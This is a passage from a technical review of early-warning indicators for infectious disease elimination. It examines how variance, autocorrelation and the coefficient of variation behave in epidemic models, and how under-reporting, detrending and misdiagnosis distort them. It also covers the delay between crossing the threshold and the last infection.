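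This levelling off explains the falling variance. Near R = 1 in the SIR model, the noise weakens as infections become rarer, as it does in the SIS model, but the rate at which swings fade hardly changes. New infections and recoveries add variance at the rate 2γI*, where I* is the equilibrium number infected, and the square of a swing shrinks at the rate μR. About half of each swing appears in the number infected and the other half in the number susceptible. The variance of the number infected is therefore roughly γI*/(μR), and putting in the endemic level gives

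V = N(R − 1)/(R0R),

which falls to zero at the threshold. For five million people without importation, the results are:

| R | Vaccine coverage | Period (years) | Mean number infected | Standard deviation | CV | Autocorrelation, one year apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0% | 2.7 | 5,670 | 526 | 9% | −0.61 |
| 5 | 71% | 5.5 | 1,420 | 485 | 34% | 0.35 |
| 2 | 88% | 10.9 | 354 | 383 | 108% | 0.80 |

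The CV rises because the mean falls much faster than the standard deviation. The autocorrelation rises mainly because the cycle gets longer. At R = 17, two readings a year apart are more than a third of a cycle apart, so a high reading tends to be followed by a low one. At R = 2, they are only a tenth of a cycle apart and are usually similar. With monthly readings, the autocorrelation would already be about 0.95 at R = 17, so it could rise only slightly.

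The theory also fails in the last row, because the standard deviation is larger than the mean. In practice, the infection would often die out between epidemics and return with an imported case. So with lasting immunity, the formulas are already unreliable at R = 2, even in a population of five million.

Importation makes the swings fade faster, because new cases keep arriving even when few people are infected. At R = 2, the 100 imported infections a year in the simulations make up less than 2% of all infections, but they shorten the fading time from 50 years to about six. In the same equations, swings last longest at an R of about 5 and fade more quickly as R falls further. O'Regan and Drake likewise found that autocorrelation rises for most of the campaign and then declines near the threshold. A manager who expected it to keep rising could mistake the decline for a setback.

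### How much data a cycle needs

A moving window has to cover several epidemic cycles before its variance or autocorrelation is informative. Five cycles at R = 2 take 55 years. A ten-year window may therefore contain one epidemic or none, and its variance will depend mostly on whether it contains one.

Campaigns also pass too quickly through the important range, where R falls from 2 to 1. The 28-year campaign crosses it in less than two years, under a fifth of a cycle, and even the 470-year campaign takes only 29 years, or fewer than three cycles. The trends that O'Regan and Drake detected must therefore come largely from earlier changes, when R was still far above 2.

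The lengthening cycle is itself a possible indicator. O'Regan and Drake calculated power spectra, which show how much of the variation in a series occurs at each frequency. As coverage rose, the dominant frequency fell sharply in the SIR model but changed only subtly in the SIS model. But following a cycle of ten years or more takes decades of records. Their models also have no seasons, which they list among the obstacles to using these methods on real diseases.

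### Treatment and the return time

A campaign can bring R down to 1 by preventing infections or by treating them so that they end sooner. The return time is shorter with treatment.

In the SIS model, the return time is 1/(β − γ). For the five-day infection at R = 5, β is 1 and γ is 0.2 a day. Reducing contacts until R = 1.3 lowers β to 0.26 and gives a return time of about 17 days. Reaching the same R with drugs leaves β at 1 and raises γ to 0.77, so infections last 1.3 days and the return time is 4.3 days. The weekly autocorrelation is 0.66 with reduced contacts and 0.20 with drugs. With drugs, the return time still goes to infinity at R = 1, but the rise comes later and is harder to see in weekly data.

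Treatment also complicates the calculation of R from autocorrelation, which needs the current infectious period. If drugs shortened that period from five days to 1.3 days and an analyst kept using five, the calculated R would be 2.15 when the true value was 1.3.

### Four ways to control malaria

O'Regan, Lillie and Drake (2015), in *Leading indicators of mosquito-borne disease elimination*, compared different kinds of control in the Ross–Macdonald model, the standard simple model of malaria. People catch the infection only from mosquitoes, and mosquitoes only from people. The reproduction number is

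R = k²pqM/(δμH),

where k is the number of bites per mosquito per day, p and q are the chances that a bite passes infection to a person or to a mosquito, M and H are the numbers of mosquitoes and people, δ is the mosquito death rate and μ is now the human recovery rate. The biting rate is squared because a mosquito has to bite twice, once to catch the parasite and once to pass it on.

O'Regan and colleagues ran each simulated campaign 500 times with weekly readings, gradually changing one quantity until R reached one. Comparison runs had the same noise but no change in control. The campaign that reduced bites represents bed nets, the one that shortened mosquito life represents indoor insecticide spraying, and the one that reduced mosquito numbers represents draining or treating breeding sites.

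| What control changes | Start | At R = 1 | Years taken | Variance in the simulations | Autocorrelation as an indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bites per mosquito per day | 0.3 | 0.02 | 7.7 | Rises | Strong |
| Number of mosquitoes | 10,000 | 44 | 27 | Rises | Strong |
| Mosquito lifespan | 10 days | 64 minutes | 25 | Falls | Weaker |
| Duration of human infection | 100 days | 11 hours | 6 | Falls | Weaker |

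The CV rose under all four kinds of control and separated the campaigns from the comparison runs well. Variance also separated them well, but only if the analyst knew whether it should rise or fall. The CV, variance and autocorrelation all had AUCs close to 1 when control reduced bites or mosquito numbers. Autocorrelation was clearly less accurate when control shortened mosquito life or human infection. O'Regan and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, since earlier work had suggested that autocorrelation might be the most robust indicator, at least for thresholds where a system collapses suddenly.

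One hypothesis is based on eigenvalues, which here are the rates at which disturbances fade. A model with two linked populations has two of these rates, and the slower one eventually determines how fast the system returns to equilibrium. Both rates decline when control reduces transmission. If control instead speeds up recovery or mosquito death, the slower rate still falls to zero at the threshold, but the faster one can increase.

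Their own parameters support this explanation. Near the threshold, the return time is approximately

T = (1/μ + 1/δ)/(R − 1),

or the average length of a human infection plus the average life of a mosquito, divided by R − 1. At R = 1.125 this is about 880 days if control has reduced bites and about 85 days if drugs have shortened infection. The faster rate matters too. With infections lasting half a day, almost everyone infected in one week has recovered by the next, and about half the variance comes from chance events that leave no trace a week later. Leaving out the environmental noise that O'Regan and colleagues added, the weekly autocorrelation would be about 0.99 under bite control but only about 0.5 under treatment.

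It is unclear how much this matters outside the model. The starting values imply an R of 225, so treatment alone would have to cut the average malaria infection from 100 days to 11 hours to bring R down to 1, and no drug will do that. Killing mosquitoes after an hour is equally unrealistic, and it would be unnecessary because the parasite has to develop inside a mosquito before it can infect anyone, a delay the model omits. If R started at 5, drugs would have to shorten infection only to 20 days, and weekly readings would still catch most infections more than once. Treatment would still weaken the autocorrelation signal, but probably much less than in the simulations.

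The moving windows have the same drawback as in the vaccination study. In the bite-control campaign, the last window starts when R is 64. R then falls from 2 to 1 in the final 83 days, which is shorter than the return time at R = 2, already nearly four months. These simulations are good evidence that different controls produce different signals, but weak evidence that an analyst could tell beforehand that the threshold was near.

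### Sudden changes and repeated treatment

Critical slowing down gives advance notice only if R spends time slightly above one. If a new insecticide cuts R from 2 to 0.8 within a few weeks, R passes through that range too quickly to produce a detectable warning before the disease starts dying out. If the insecticide cuts R to 1.05 instead, the indicators can show that R is now close to one, but only after prevalence has settled and enough further data have accumulated. At R = 1.05, each return time for the five-day infection is 100 days.

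O'Regan and colleagues distinguish "pulse" interventions, which programmes deploy as fast as they can, from "press" interventions, which programmes maintain until elimination. They acknowledge that many campaigns are pulses, but defend their gradual model by arguing that elimination also needs hospitals, drainage and mosquito-control networks, which take years to build. That is reasonable for a whole programme. However, one of their examples of slow deployment is bed-net use among children in four Kenyan districts, which rose from 7% in 2004–2005 to 67% in 2006–2007. An increase that large in about two years is fast for an infection that lasts 100 days.

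Mass drug treatment, in which a programme treats a whole community at intervals, breaks the assumption differently. A round of drugs removes infections but may leave the conditions for transmission as they were, so prevalence drops and then grows back. If infection would multiply by a factor g between rounds when it is rare, and each round cures a share c of infected people, each cycle multiplies the number infected by

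m = g(1 − c).

The infection dies out if regular treatment keeps m below one. With g = 6, each round must cure more than 83% of infections. If treatment stops, the sixfold growth resumes from the remaining infections.

Slowing down still occurs here, but it appears from one round to the next. If infection follows the SIS model between rounds, the correlation between surveys taken just before successive rounds is 1/m for small fluctuations. With g = 6, this is 0.56 when each round cures 70% of infections and 0.83 when it cures 80%. The signal is clear in theory, but ten years of annual treatment give only ten readings. Monthly surveys would not help much, because the drop and regrowth around each round would obscure the random fluctuations.

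### Worms that need to mate

Some parasitic worms, such as those that cause lymphatic filariasis (elephantiasis), have to mate inside a human body to reproduce. When worms are rare, many females live in people who carry no male. The worm population can therefore die out even if R, calculated as if every female had mated, is above one.

If people carry w worms on average, half of them male, and the worms are scattered at random, the chance that a female shares her host with at least one male is 1 − exp(−w/2). Ignoring crowding, the worm population grows only if R times this chance exceeds one. At R = 3, that requires more than 0.81 worms per person. Below this breakpoint, the population declines without further treatment, even though R is well above one. Real worms cluster in a minority of people, which makes lone females less common and lowers the breakpoint.

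At high worm burdens, crowding limits growth and creates a stable endemic level. If control slowly reduces transmission, that level falls and the breakpoint rises until they meet at an R above one, and the population then collapses. Many worms are still present when the two levels meet, so there is still plenty of noise, and the variance can rise much more before the collapse than it does in the SIS model.

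Mass treatment can push the worm burden below the breakpoint without changing R. This happens without the gradual loss of stability that the usual indicators detect, so they give no warning. The speed at which worms return after a round of treatment would be more useful, since a population just above the breakpoint grows back very slowly. If the burden is below the breakpoint, the programme can stop treatment even though R would be above one if all the females found mates. Malaria has no such breakpoint in the standard model, so stopping treatment with R above one would bring the disease back.

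### Rising variance without a threshold

Most of the earlier examples are missed signals, in which an indicator stays flat or moves the wrong way even though the threshold is near. False alarms also occur, because disturbances in the SIR model can grow before they fade. Looker and colleagues show how this temporary growth can raise the variance with no change in R0.

In the measles-like population at R = 17, for example, 100 extra infections lead to a shortage of about 640 susceptible people roughly eight months later. Looker and colleagues calculate when such growth can occur during an outbreak, as the numbers of susceptible and infected people change.

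In one example, R0 is 4, infections last 14 days, and 40% of the population is susceptible at the start. The variance in the number infected peaks twice, although R0 never changes and the equilibrium stays stable. The second, smaller peak comes from the interaction between susceptible and infected numbers at a time when, based on the eigenvalues alone, fluctuations should be shrinking. Simulated outbreaks matched the calculation well in populations of 10,000 and 100,000. In a population of 1,000, some outbreaks took off late, which spread the runs apart and smoothed out the second peak.

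An analyst could easily mistake such a rise for a sign that elimination is near. At the peak of every epidemic, the average number of people each case infects passes through one, even if R0 is 4 and the disease is nowhere near elimination. Looker and colleagues want to use the accompanying changes in variance to anticipate epidemic peaks and troughs. They also suggest that these changes hid some of the effects of new variants and control measures in COVID-19 data.

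Their other main example has an R0 of 0.84 and starts with 10% of people infected. The variance rises at first even though the outbreak is shrinking from the first day. This is less worrying than it sounds, because every run in the basic version starts with the same number of infected people, so the variance begins at zero and can only go up.

Looker and colleagues calculate variance across thousands of simulated outbreaks on the same day, while a country has only one outbreak and has to calculate variance over time. They point out that the two measures are not interchangeable when conditions are changing. Because they simulated outbreaks rather than control campaigns, their results establish that false alarms are possible but not how often a programme would face one.

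One proposal is to measure how strongly disturbances can grow before fading, alongside the usual indicators, to help distinguish between two possible causes of a change in them. For a vaccination campaign, the direction of the change is already a clue. In O'Regan and Drake's SIR model, variance falls as vaccination coverage slowly approaches the threshold. If variance starts rising in a disease like measles, a new outbreak is a more likely explanation than approaching elimination.

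## Extracting the signals from reported cases

The formulas for variance, autocorrelation and the CV apply to the number of people infected at a given moment, and they assume the analyst knows its average. A health ministry usually has counts of new cases from a single country, which miss many infections. These differences weaken the indicators, and some reverse the direction an indicator should move.

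### New cases and infected people

Someone who stays infected for five days counts toward prevalence on all five days but toward incidence only once. A chance excess of infections therefore stays in the prevalence figures until those people recover. It appears in the daily count of new cases on one day and affects later counts only through the further infections it causes.

Southall and colleagues treat the number of new cases in a short interval as a Poisson count, which describes independent events such as broken legs and has a variance equal to its mean. As a disease approaches elimination, the mean number of new cases falls, so the variance of incidence should fall too, even while the variance of prevalence rises.

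The approximation isn't exact, because infections cause further infections. The linear theory used for prevalence can include that dependence. For the five-day infection in 10,000 people, with R falling slowly enough for prevalence to settle, it gives:

| R | Mean new cases a day | Variance of prevalence | Variance of daily cases | Variance of weekly cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,600 | 2,000 | 1,410 | 7,750 |
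| 2 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 7,000 |
| 1.3 | 462 | 7,690 | 670 | 12,450 |
| 1.1 | 182 | 9,090 | 510 | 16,590 |

The variance of daily cases falls by almost two-thirds, but the variance of weekly cases more than doubles. Near the threshold, an excess of infections lasts for weeks, so it raises all seven daily counts together and makes the weekly total vary much more than a Poisson count would. Southall and colleagues found that their approximation worked for reporting intervals of up to three days when the infection lasted five days. An analyst therefore has to compare the reporting interval with the length of the infection before predicting whether variance will rise or fall.

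Southall and colleagues tested the daily case in simulations of the same infection and population. They ran the campaign 500 times, with R falling from 5 to 0 over 500 days and crossing 1 on day 400. In the comparison runs, R stayed at 5. They measured each indicator's trend with Kendall's τ and, unlike O'Regan and Drake, kept its direction when calculating the AUC, so 1 means that a rising trend separates the runs perfectly and 0 means that a falling trend does. The AUC for variance was close to 1 for prevalence and close to 0 for incidence. Variance therefore separated the runs very well in both kinds of data, but anyone who expected it to rise would have misinterpreted the incidence data.

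The coefficient of variation (CV) rose in both prevalence and incidence data and separated the runs almost perfectly. Autocorrelation worked well for prevalence but less well for incidence, because most of the chance variation in a daily case count is unrelated to the next day's count, which weakens the correlation. At R = 1.3, the linear theory gives a one-day autocorrelation of 0.94 for prevalence and only 0.30 for daily cases.

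These scores are less impressive than they look, because the simulations assumed that surveillance finds every case, and cases never declined in the comparison runs. If the variance of incidence just follows the mean, a fall in variance adds little information beyond the case count.

### The rate of incidence

Southall and colleagues suggest analysing the rate of incidence instead, which is the number of new infections expected per day given the current numbers of infected and susceptible people (βSI/N). It has the same threshold as prevalence and doesn't include the Poisson noise. The rate can't be observed directly, so they estimated it by averaging daily cases over the previous 30 days, then calculated the variance of those averages.

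The estimated variance peaked near the threshold, as it should, for averaging periods from 10 to 125 days. Early in the campaign, however, its size was wrong for every period tried. The paper attributes this to R changing too quickly, because the estimate improved in a slower campaign that started at R = 1.2. Another possible cause is the short return time. At R = 5 a disturbance lasts 1.25 days, so a 30-day average removes nearly all of it, reducing the variance from about 720 for the true rate to about 33. At R = 1.2 a disturbance lasts 25 days and the average retains most of it, so the slower campaign would have avoided this problem too.

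The error also makes the remedy look better than it is. By Southall and colleagues' own formula, the variance of the true rate at equilibrium falls from 720 at R = 5 to zero at R = 2, then climbs to about 400 near the threshold. It reaches zero at R = 2 because half the population is infected, so an extra infected person adds as much transmission as the loss of a susceptible person removes. Averaging hides the high early values, so the variance appears to rise steadily.

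Vaccination gave a weaker signal. When Southall and colleagues vaccinated a growing share of newcomers to the population, the variance of the true rate rose only slightly before the threshold, and its overall trend was downward (τ = −1). They concluded that the rise would be hard to detect in real data. The 30-day averages still rose clearly, much as they did under falling transmission, but they are hard to trust because their trend is so much stronger than the trend in the variance they are meant to estimate.

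### Subtracting the trend

During a campaign, cases decline as well as fluctuate. If an analyst ignored the decline, a steady fall from 2,000 cases to 1,000 within one moving window would look like a large variance. Detrending means subtracting the long-term trend so that only the fluctuations remain. Southall and colleagues could subtract the average of all their simulation runs, but a country has only one series of case counts, so analysts usually subtract a moving average of that series instead.

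Gama Dessavre and colleagues compared two ways of removing the trend in their SIS model of 20,000 people, in which an infection lasts five years. When they subtracted the average of many runs, the variance rose as theory predicts. When they subtracted a moving average of a single run, the variance gradually declined. They also calculated the variance in moving windows of different sizes, and a wide range of sizes gave nearly the right answer once the correct trend was removed, so the choice of window did not cause the decline.

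A moving average follows slow fluctuations as well as the trend, so subtracting it removes both. The more slowly infection levels recover, the more of the signal this removes. The moving-average windows held 50 readings, or five years of data, while the return time in the model is 1.25 years at R = 5, five years at R = 2 and 17 years at R = 1.3. In a simplified calculation, a five-year stretch measured around its own average retains about 62% of the true variance at R = 5, 26% at R = 2 and 9% at R = 1.3. As R falls from 5 to 1.3, the true variance rises from 4,000 to about 15,400, but the measured variance falls from about 2,500 to 1,400.

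A longer window keeps more of the slow fluctuations but also some of the decline caused by the campaign, which can produce a false rise. Gama Dessavre and colleagues also tried weighted averages, straight lines and curves fitted within each window, and wavelets, which split a series into slow and fast components. All of these methods produced spurious results at some settings.

The coefficient of variation (CV) was more reliable. Even after moving-average detrending, it rose sharply once a successful campaign had crossed the threshold, though later than theory predicts, and it stayed flat in a campaign that stalled. But much of the rise that remains after detrending occurs simply because fewer people are infected. When a window is short compared with the return time, the measured variance is roughly proportional to the number infected, so the measured CV is roughly inversely proportional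 to the square root of that number. In the simplified calculation, the measured CV rises from 0.31% at R = 5 to 0.82% at R = 1.3, while the true CV rises from 0.40% to 2.7%.

### A stalled campaign as the comparison

Comparing a successful campaign with no campaign, as O'Regan and Drake did, favours any indicator that responds to falling case numbers. A programme manager already knows that there is a campaign and that cases are down, but not whether the campaign has done enough.

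Gama Dessavre and colleagues compared 50 campaigns that crossed R = 1 with 50 that stalled at R = 1.3. These groups are harder to tell apart because cases fall in both, and the two campaigns are identical for most of their length. They tested the indicators from the crossing onward because they wanted to certify that R had already fallen below 1, so the results give no evidence that the indicators provide advance warning.

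The coefficient of variation (CV) generally did better than the variance. Its trend, measured with Kendall's τ, separated the two groups almost perfectly, while the trend in variance was barely better than chance. Classifying runs by the level of variance at a single moment meant counting low variance as a sign of success, which is the opposite of what critical slowing down predicts. The moving average produced better classifications at a single moment than more accurate detrending did, because it smoothed out much of the noise, so an indicator can be useful even when it doesn't measure what the theory says it measures.

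But it isn't clear that any indicator was needed. Solving the SIS equation for the two campaigns gives about 3,000 infected people at the crossing in the successful campaign and 4,800 in the stalled one, with a standard deviation of less than 150 in each. The number infected would have separated the groups by itself. A real manager wouldn't know in advance how many infections to expect in a stalled campaign, but wouldn't know what CV to expect either. A stricter test would measure how much information an indicator adds beyond the case count, ideally using campaigns that stall at different values of R in populations of different sizes.

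### Neighbouring populations

Using data from several similar places can avoid the detrending problem. If a campaign lowers transmission equally in four neighbouring districts, they share a downward trend, but their chance fluctuations are partly independent. Subtracting the four-district average from each district's case counts removes the trend and leaves most of the fluctuations, however slow they are. If the fluctuations are fully independent, three-quarters of their variance remains with four districts and eight-ninths with nine.

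Gama Dessavre and colleagues split their 20,000 people into four or nine groups on a grid, with some movement between adjacent groups. With four groups, the method recovered much of the predicted rise in variance. With nine, the signal was stronger and matched theory more closely, even from a single simulated history. More movement generally made the method less accurate, because the groups then fluctuate together and subtracting their average removes part of the signal.

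The groups had identical transmission rates, unlike real districts. If control works faster in a town than in the villages around it, the difference between the town and the average will have a trend, which an analyst could mistake for a slow fluctuation. Gama Dessavre and colleagues acknowledge that identical groups are unrealistic and leave the more general case for later work.

Looker, Rock and Dyson (2025), in *Identifying COVID-19 peaks using early warning signals*, applied the method to real surveillance data from 315 local authorities in the United Kingdom. To look for the peaks of epidemic waves, they subtracted from each authority's case rate the average for its health service region. In their simulations with 80% of cases reported, the variance of case counts rose steadily until the peak. That result doesn't carry over to elimination, because the variance may simply have followed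 the mean, which rises before a peak but falls as a disease approaches elimination.

### Infections that surveillance misses

Suppose that a survey or clinic finds each current infection with probability q, independently of the others. If I people are infected on average and the true variance is V, the mean number found is qI and its variance is q²V + q(1 − q)I. The first term is the real fluctuation, scaled down, and the second comes from chance in which infections surveillance finds. Dividing by the square of the mean gives

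CV² (reported) = CV² (true) + (1 − q)/(qI).

For the five-day infection in 10,000 people, the true CV increases more than sixfold, from 0.6% at R = 5 to 3.8% at R = 1.3. With q at 5%, the reported CV only doubles, from 4.9% to 9.8%. Nearly all of that doubling occurs because the average number of infections found falls from 400 to 115. A condition that doesn't spread, such as broken legs, would have a CV of 5.0% at an average count of 400 and 9.3% at 115.

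Missed infections also weaken autocorrelation. At R = 1.3 and q = 5%, only about 15% of the variance in the reported numbers comes from real fluctuations, so the weekly autocorrelation drops from 0.66 to about 0.10. Someone who calculated R from that figure would get about 2.7.

Random under-reporting does not, however, change how quickly the autocorrelation declines as the interval grows. In the same example, the autocorrelation is about 0.10 after one week and 0.064 after two, and the ratio is still 0.66, which gives the correct R. *Disentangling reporting and disease transmission* (O'Dea and Drake, 2018) showed that the reporting probability does not affect this decay in a model of imported cases with R below one. The paper recommends estimating the decay from several intervals instead of relying on the autocorrelation at a single interval.

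The autocorrelation can be too small to measure reliably. With ten years of weekly data, chance gives an estimate an error of roughly 0.04, so a true value of 0.064 could easily appear as 0.02 or 0.11. O'Dea and colleagues found a similar limit when they simulated 20 years of weekly case reports at R = 0.9. As the reporting probability fell, fewer records contained enough information to estimate the distance to the threshold, though the estimates that could be made were not clearly less accurate.

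They also found that the length of the record can matter more than the frequency of observation. At R = 2, in an SIR model whose epidemic cycle lasts about 11 years, roughly 1,000 weekly readings gave much better estimates than 1,000 daily ones. They suggest that the interval between readings be shorter than the return time, and that the record be much longer than the return time. For case counts, Brett and colleagues recommend a reporting period longer than the gap between one case and the cases it causes. In their simulations of emerging diseases, autocorrelation performed worst when the infection lasted a month and the counts were weekly, especially if surveillance missed most cases.

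### Why studies disagree about the CV

Southall and colleagues call the CV a robust indicator of elimination. O'Dea and Drake call it a poor one, and Brett and colleagues call it unreliable. Part of the disagreement comes from what each study tested. Southall and colleagues compared different kinds of data but assumed perfect reporting, so their result does not account for missed cases. The other two studies examined imperfect reporting, but for emerging diseases.

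Brett and colleagues were surprised to find that the coefficient of variation (CV) could work better when surveillance missed more cases. With weekly counts and only 4.7% of cases reported, it separated emerging diseases from non-spreading ones perfectly. This happens because the CV in theory stays constant as a disease emerges, but reporting noise adds a term that shrinks as cases increase, so the reported CV falls. An analyst can detect this trend, but it contains no more information than the rising case count.

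As cases decline during elimination, reporting noise contributes more to the coefficient of variation (CV) and pushes it upward, as critical slowing down is also expected to do. A simulation with constant reporting and an untreated comparison population would therefore give the CV a high score even if reporting noise had hidden nearly all of the slowing. Such a score would show that the CV still has a trend, but not that the trend still measures the distance to the elimination threshold.

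O'Dea and Drake object that the CV changes whenever the reporting probability does. This is a serious problem for an elimination programme, which may well search harder for cases as they become rare. In the example, if the reporting probability rose from 5% to 20% while R fell from 5 to 1.3, the reported CV would rise only from 4.9% to 5.6%. If the reporting probability fell from 5% to 1.3% while R stayed at 5, the CV would double to 9.8% with no progress against the disease.

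Errors that come in bunches distort the indicators more. A district might report nothing for weeks and then send in a backlog, or a clinic might start testing everyone after its first positive result. Brett and colleagues represented such errors with a negative binomial distribution, which adds roughly a constant, 1/ϕ, to the squared CV. A smaller ϕ means more erratic reporting. At ϕ = 1, the reported CV in the example would be about 100% at both R = 5 and R = 1.3. At ϕ = 0.01, their most extreme setting, a week with ten true cases and one expected report would produce no reports 95% of the time. The CV failed at this value of ϕ whatever the other settings, and most other indicators also did badly.

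O’Dea and Drake propose a replacement that random under-reporting doesn't change. For counts m, the normalised second factorial moment is the average of m(m − 1) divided by the square of the average of m. It equals

1 + CV² − 1/mean,

so it subtracts the small-number effect from the CV. They simulated ten years of weekly reports in which the average rose from one case to five, either because transmission increased or because reporting did. The new indicator responded only to transmission. But in a single series its random variation was about five times larger than the change it was supposed to reveal, and it became dependable only when they averaged 1,000 series. A country with hundreds of reporting districts might come close to that, if the districts are similar and their outbreaks mostly independent.

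### Cases of something else

Surveillance can also count people who don't have the disease. Arnold and Ferrari (2025), in *Diagnostic Uncertainty Limits the Potential of Early Warning Signals*, simulated measles alongside other illnesses that cause fever and a rash, with imperfect tests to tell them apart. They studied emergence in a population of 500,000, where vaccination declined and R rose toward one from below. In the comparison runs, vaccination stayed high and R remained below one but could still rise slowly.

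Even with a perfect test, the best indicator, autocovariance (autocorrelation multiplied by variance), had an AUC of only about 0.70. Brett and colleagues reported scores close to 1, but their comparison disease didn't spread at all. The task is harder with a more realistic comparison, as it was with stalled campaigns.

Arnold and Ferrari then used a test that was right for 90% of people with measles and 90% of people without it. The main indicators worked about as well as before when the other illnesses occurred at a steady rate, even with seven times as many other cases as measles cases. But no indicator was much better than chance when the other illnesses came in large epidemics, as rubella does, because the false positives then rose and fell in waves that couldn't be distinguished from changes in measles using the indicators.

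For each indicator, Arnold and Ferrari also searched for the alarm rule that best distinguished the two sets of runs. With a perfect test, the best rule based on the CV was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. The best rules based on the variance and on the average number of cases were each right 72% of the time. These figures are probably optimistic, because Arnold and Ferrari chose and scored the rules on the same simulations.

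Misdiagnosis is likely to be a bigger problem for elimination, because the target disease becomes rarer while the diseases mistaken for it continue. Suppose that each month 100 people with other rashes are tested for measles and ten wrongly test positive. If there are also 100 measles cases a month, the test detects 90 of them, and nine in ten positives are real. If there are only ten measles cases, it detects nine, and more than half of the positives are false. As measles declines further, the reported count levels off near ten a month and the CV stops rising, so a campaign that was working would appear to have stalled.

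## The delay between crossing the threshold and the last infection

Infection doesn't disappear as soon as R falls below one, because the remaining chains of transmission take time to run out. This lag between crossing a threshold and the visible change it leads to, here the end of the last infection, is called bifurcation delay. *Waiting time to infectious disease emergence* (Dibble, O'Dea and colleagues, 2016) studied the delay in the opposite direction, between R rising above one and the first major epidemic. That delay depends on how often infection arrives from outside and how fast R is rising. In elimination, the delay depends mainly on how far R is below one and, to a lesser extent, on how many people are infected.

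### Extinction while R is above one

Infection can also die out by chance before R reaches one. In the SIS model, this requires recoveries to outnumber new infections over a long run of chance events, and the average wait grows exponentially with population size, as Brightwell, House and Luczak (2013) note in *Extinction times in the subcritical stochastic SIS logistic epidemic*. With the five-day infection at R = 1.3, a village of 100 people has about 23 infected at equilibrium and loses the infection after about 19 months on average. In a closed town of 1,000, the average wait is longer than the age of the universe. Infections that leave lasting immunity die out much more easily, in the lulls between epidemics.

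Chance extinction does not change R, so imported cases can bring the disease back. In the simplest model that Dibble and colleagues use, an imported case starts a major outbreak with probability 1 − 1/R, or 23% at R = 1.3. With one imported case a year, it would take more than four years on average for a major outbreak to bring the disease back to the village. Until then, imported cases would cause little or no spread, and a health officer could easily conclude that R was below one. At R = 1.3, ten imported cases in a row would fail to start a major outbreak about 7% of the time.

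The threshold is also less sharp in a small population. At exactly R = 1, an SIS infection that starts out widespread lasts about 2√N infectious periods on average, according to a formula that Brightwell and colleagues cite. For the five-day infection, that is about three years in a town of 10,000 and 85 years in a country of ten million.

### How long the last infections take

Below the threshold, once infection is rare, each current infection starts a separate chain. The earlier model of imported cases, without the importation, is the linear birth–death process, in which every current infection causes new ones at rate γR and ends at rate γ. The probability that one infection and all its descendants have ended by time t is

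(1 − E)/(1 − RE), where E = exp(−γ(1 − R)t).

E is the fraction of the original number of infections that remains on average. If I people are infected now, all I chains have to end, so the probability of extinction is this expression raised to the power I. For large I, it is close to exp(−I(1 − R)E). Setting that to one half and solving for t gives the median time to extinction:

t = [ln(I(1 − R)) + 0.37]/(γ(1 − R)).

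The 0.37 is −ln(ln 2). The formula works when I(1 − R) is well above one and the population is much larger than I/(1 − R). For 1,000 infections that last ten days each, the exact process gives:

| R | Time for the average number infected to halve | Median time to extinction | Time until extinction is 95% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14 days | 132 days | 184 days |
| 0.9 | 69 days | 498 days | 758 days |
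| 0.99 | 693 days | 2,740 days | 5,280 days |

At R = 0.99, the programme has a 50% chance of eliminating the disease within seven and a half years, and it takes more than 14 years for that chance to reach 95%. The delay comes from the same slowing that the leading indicators are meant to detect, since the remaining infections and disturbances both decline at the rate γ(1 − R). A campaign that only just crosses the threshold therefore has to maintain control for years, and lowering R from 0.99 to 0.9 would shorten that period by about six years.

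The delay is much more sensitive to R than to the number of infections. If a programme counts 1,000 infections but surveillance misses nine in ten, there are actually 10,000, and the median delay at R = 0.9 rises from 498 days to about 730. If the count is right but R is 0.95 instead of 0.9, the median rises to about 860 days. Few programmes could estimate R precisely enough to distinguish those two values from a handful of cases.

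Close to the threshold, projecting the decline forward to one infected person gives far too late a date for the last infection. At R = 0.99, the average number infected takes almost 19 years to fall from 1,000 to one, but half of all simulations have no infections left by year seven and a half. The average is then still about 65, because the other half have about 130 infections each. Brightwell and colleagues suggest projecting the decline to 1/(1 − R) infections instead, which is 100 at R = 0.99 and two at R = 0.5. Extinction then usually falls within a few multiples of 1/(γ(1 − R)) of the projected date. Near the threshold that is a wide range, during which the number infected rises and falls and may come close to zero several times before reaching it.

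These figures assume that R stays constant after it crosses the threshold. If 1,000 people have the ten-day infection when R reaches one, and R keeps falling by 0.1 a year, the calculated median delay is about 21 months. Most of the delay comes from stopping improvements just below the threshold.

### Low numbers in real campaigns

Brightwell and colleagues compare their theory with the last years of smallpox, but their argument is weak. They estimate that between 1958 and 1973 there were about two million cases, with roughly 2,000 people infected at any moment. They infer that the average R was within about 0.001 of one because the number infected changed so little. They say an R of 0.999 would imply about 20 years of fluctuation at low numbers, which roughly fits the record. But each case infects one other on average at any endemic equilibrium, so steady numbers are just as compatible with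 smallpox remaining endemic in some countries at an R well above one. Brightwell and colleagues themselves call the connection tentative.

Malaria has a longer delay because untreated infections last so long. In *Endemicity response timelines for Plasmodium falciparum elimination*, Smith and Hay (2009) assumed they last 200 days on average. They calculated that, once prevalence had fallen to 1% in a population of a million, elimination would take 6.3 years with no transmission, 12.6 years at R = 0.5 and 63 years at R = 0.9.

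Those figures look too high. Smith and Hay define elimination as the point when one infected person remains. Starting from 10,000 infections, that is a 10,000-fold decline, but their numbers match a 100,000-fold decline. They also project the average, which overstates the wait near the threshold. The birth–death process gives median waits of about 10 years at R = 0.5 and 40 years at R = 0.9. By either estimate, getting R below one is not enough to eliminate the disease within a political lifetime. *A framework for assessing the feasibility of malaria elimination* recommends an R below 0.5, citing Smith and Hay's timelines.

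A prevalence of 1% doesn't show that R is below one. In one of Smith and Hay's calculations, prevalence starts at 50% and falls to 1% after 7.4 years if R is 0.9. If R is 1.05, it also falls to 1%, after 13.4 years, but then settles at 0.7%. Smith and Hay recommend planning the last phase around the number of people infected instead of prevalence, since 1% is ten people in a village of 1,000 and 10,000 people in a city of a million.

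There has been some doubt about whether R = 1 is the right threshold for malaria. In some simple models, established malaria can persist indefinitely even when R is below one, so the delay would never end. Griffin (2016), in *Is a reproduction number of one a threshold for Plasmodium falciparum malaria*, checked two more detailed models fitted to field data. Neither showed this behaviour at its best-fitting values, because immunity makes infected people less infectious. In these models, malaria dies out locally if R stays below one for long enough.

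*How long is the last mile?* (Cohen, Kandula and colleagues, 2022) gives the best record of the length of the last phase. It uses annual case counts from malaria programmes that had achieved at least one year without local cases. In the 42 programmes where the start of a steep decline could be identified, the median time from that year to the first year without local cases was 12 years, and half took between 8 and 16. Five years before reaching zero, the median territory still had 164 cases, less than 1% of its earlier average.

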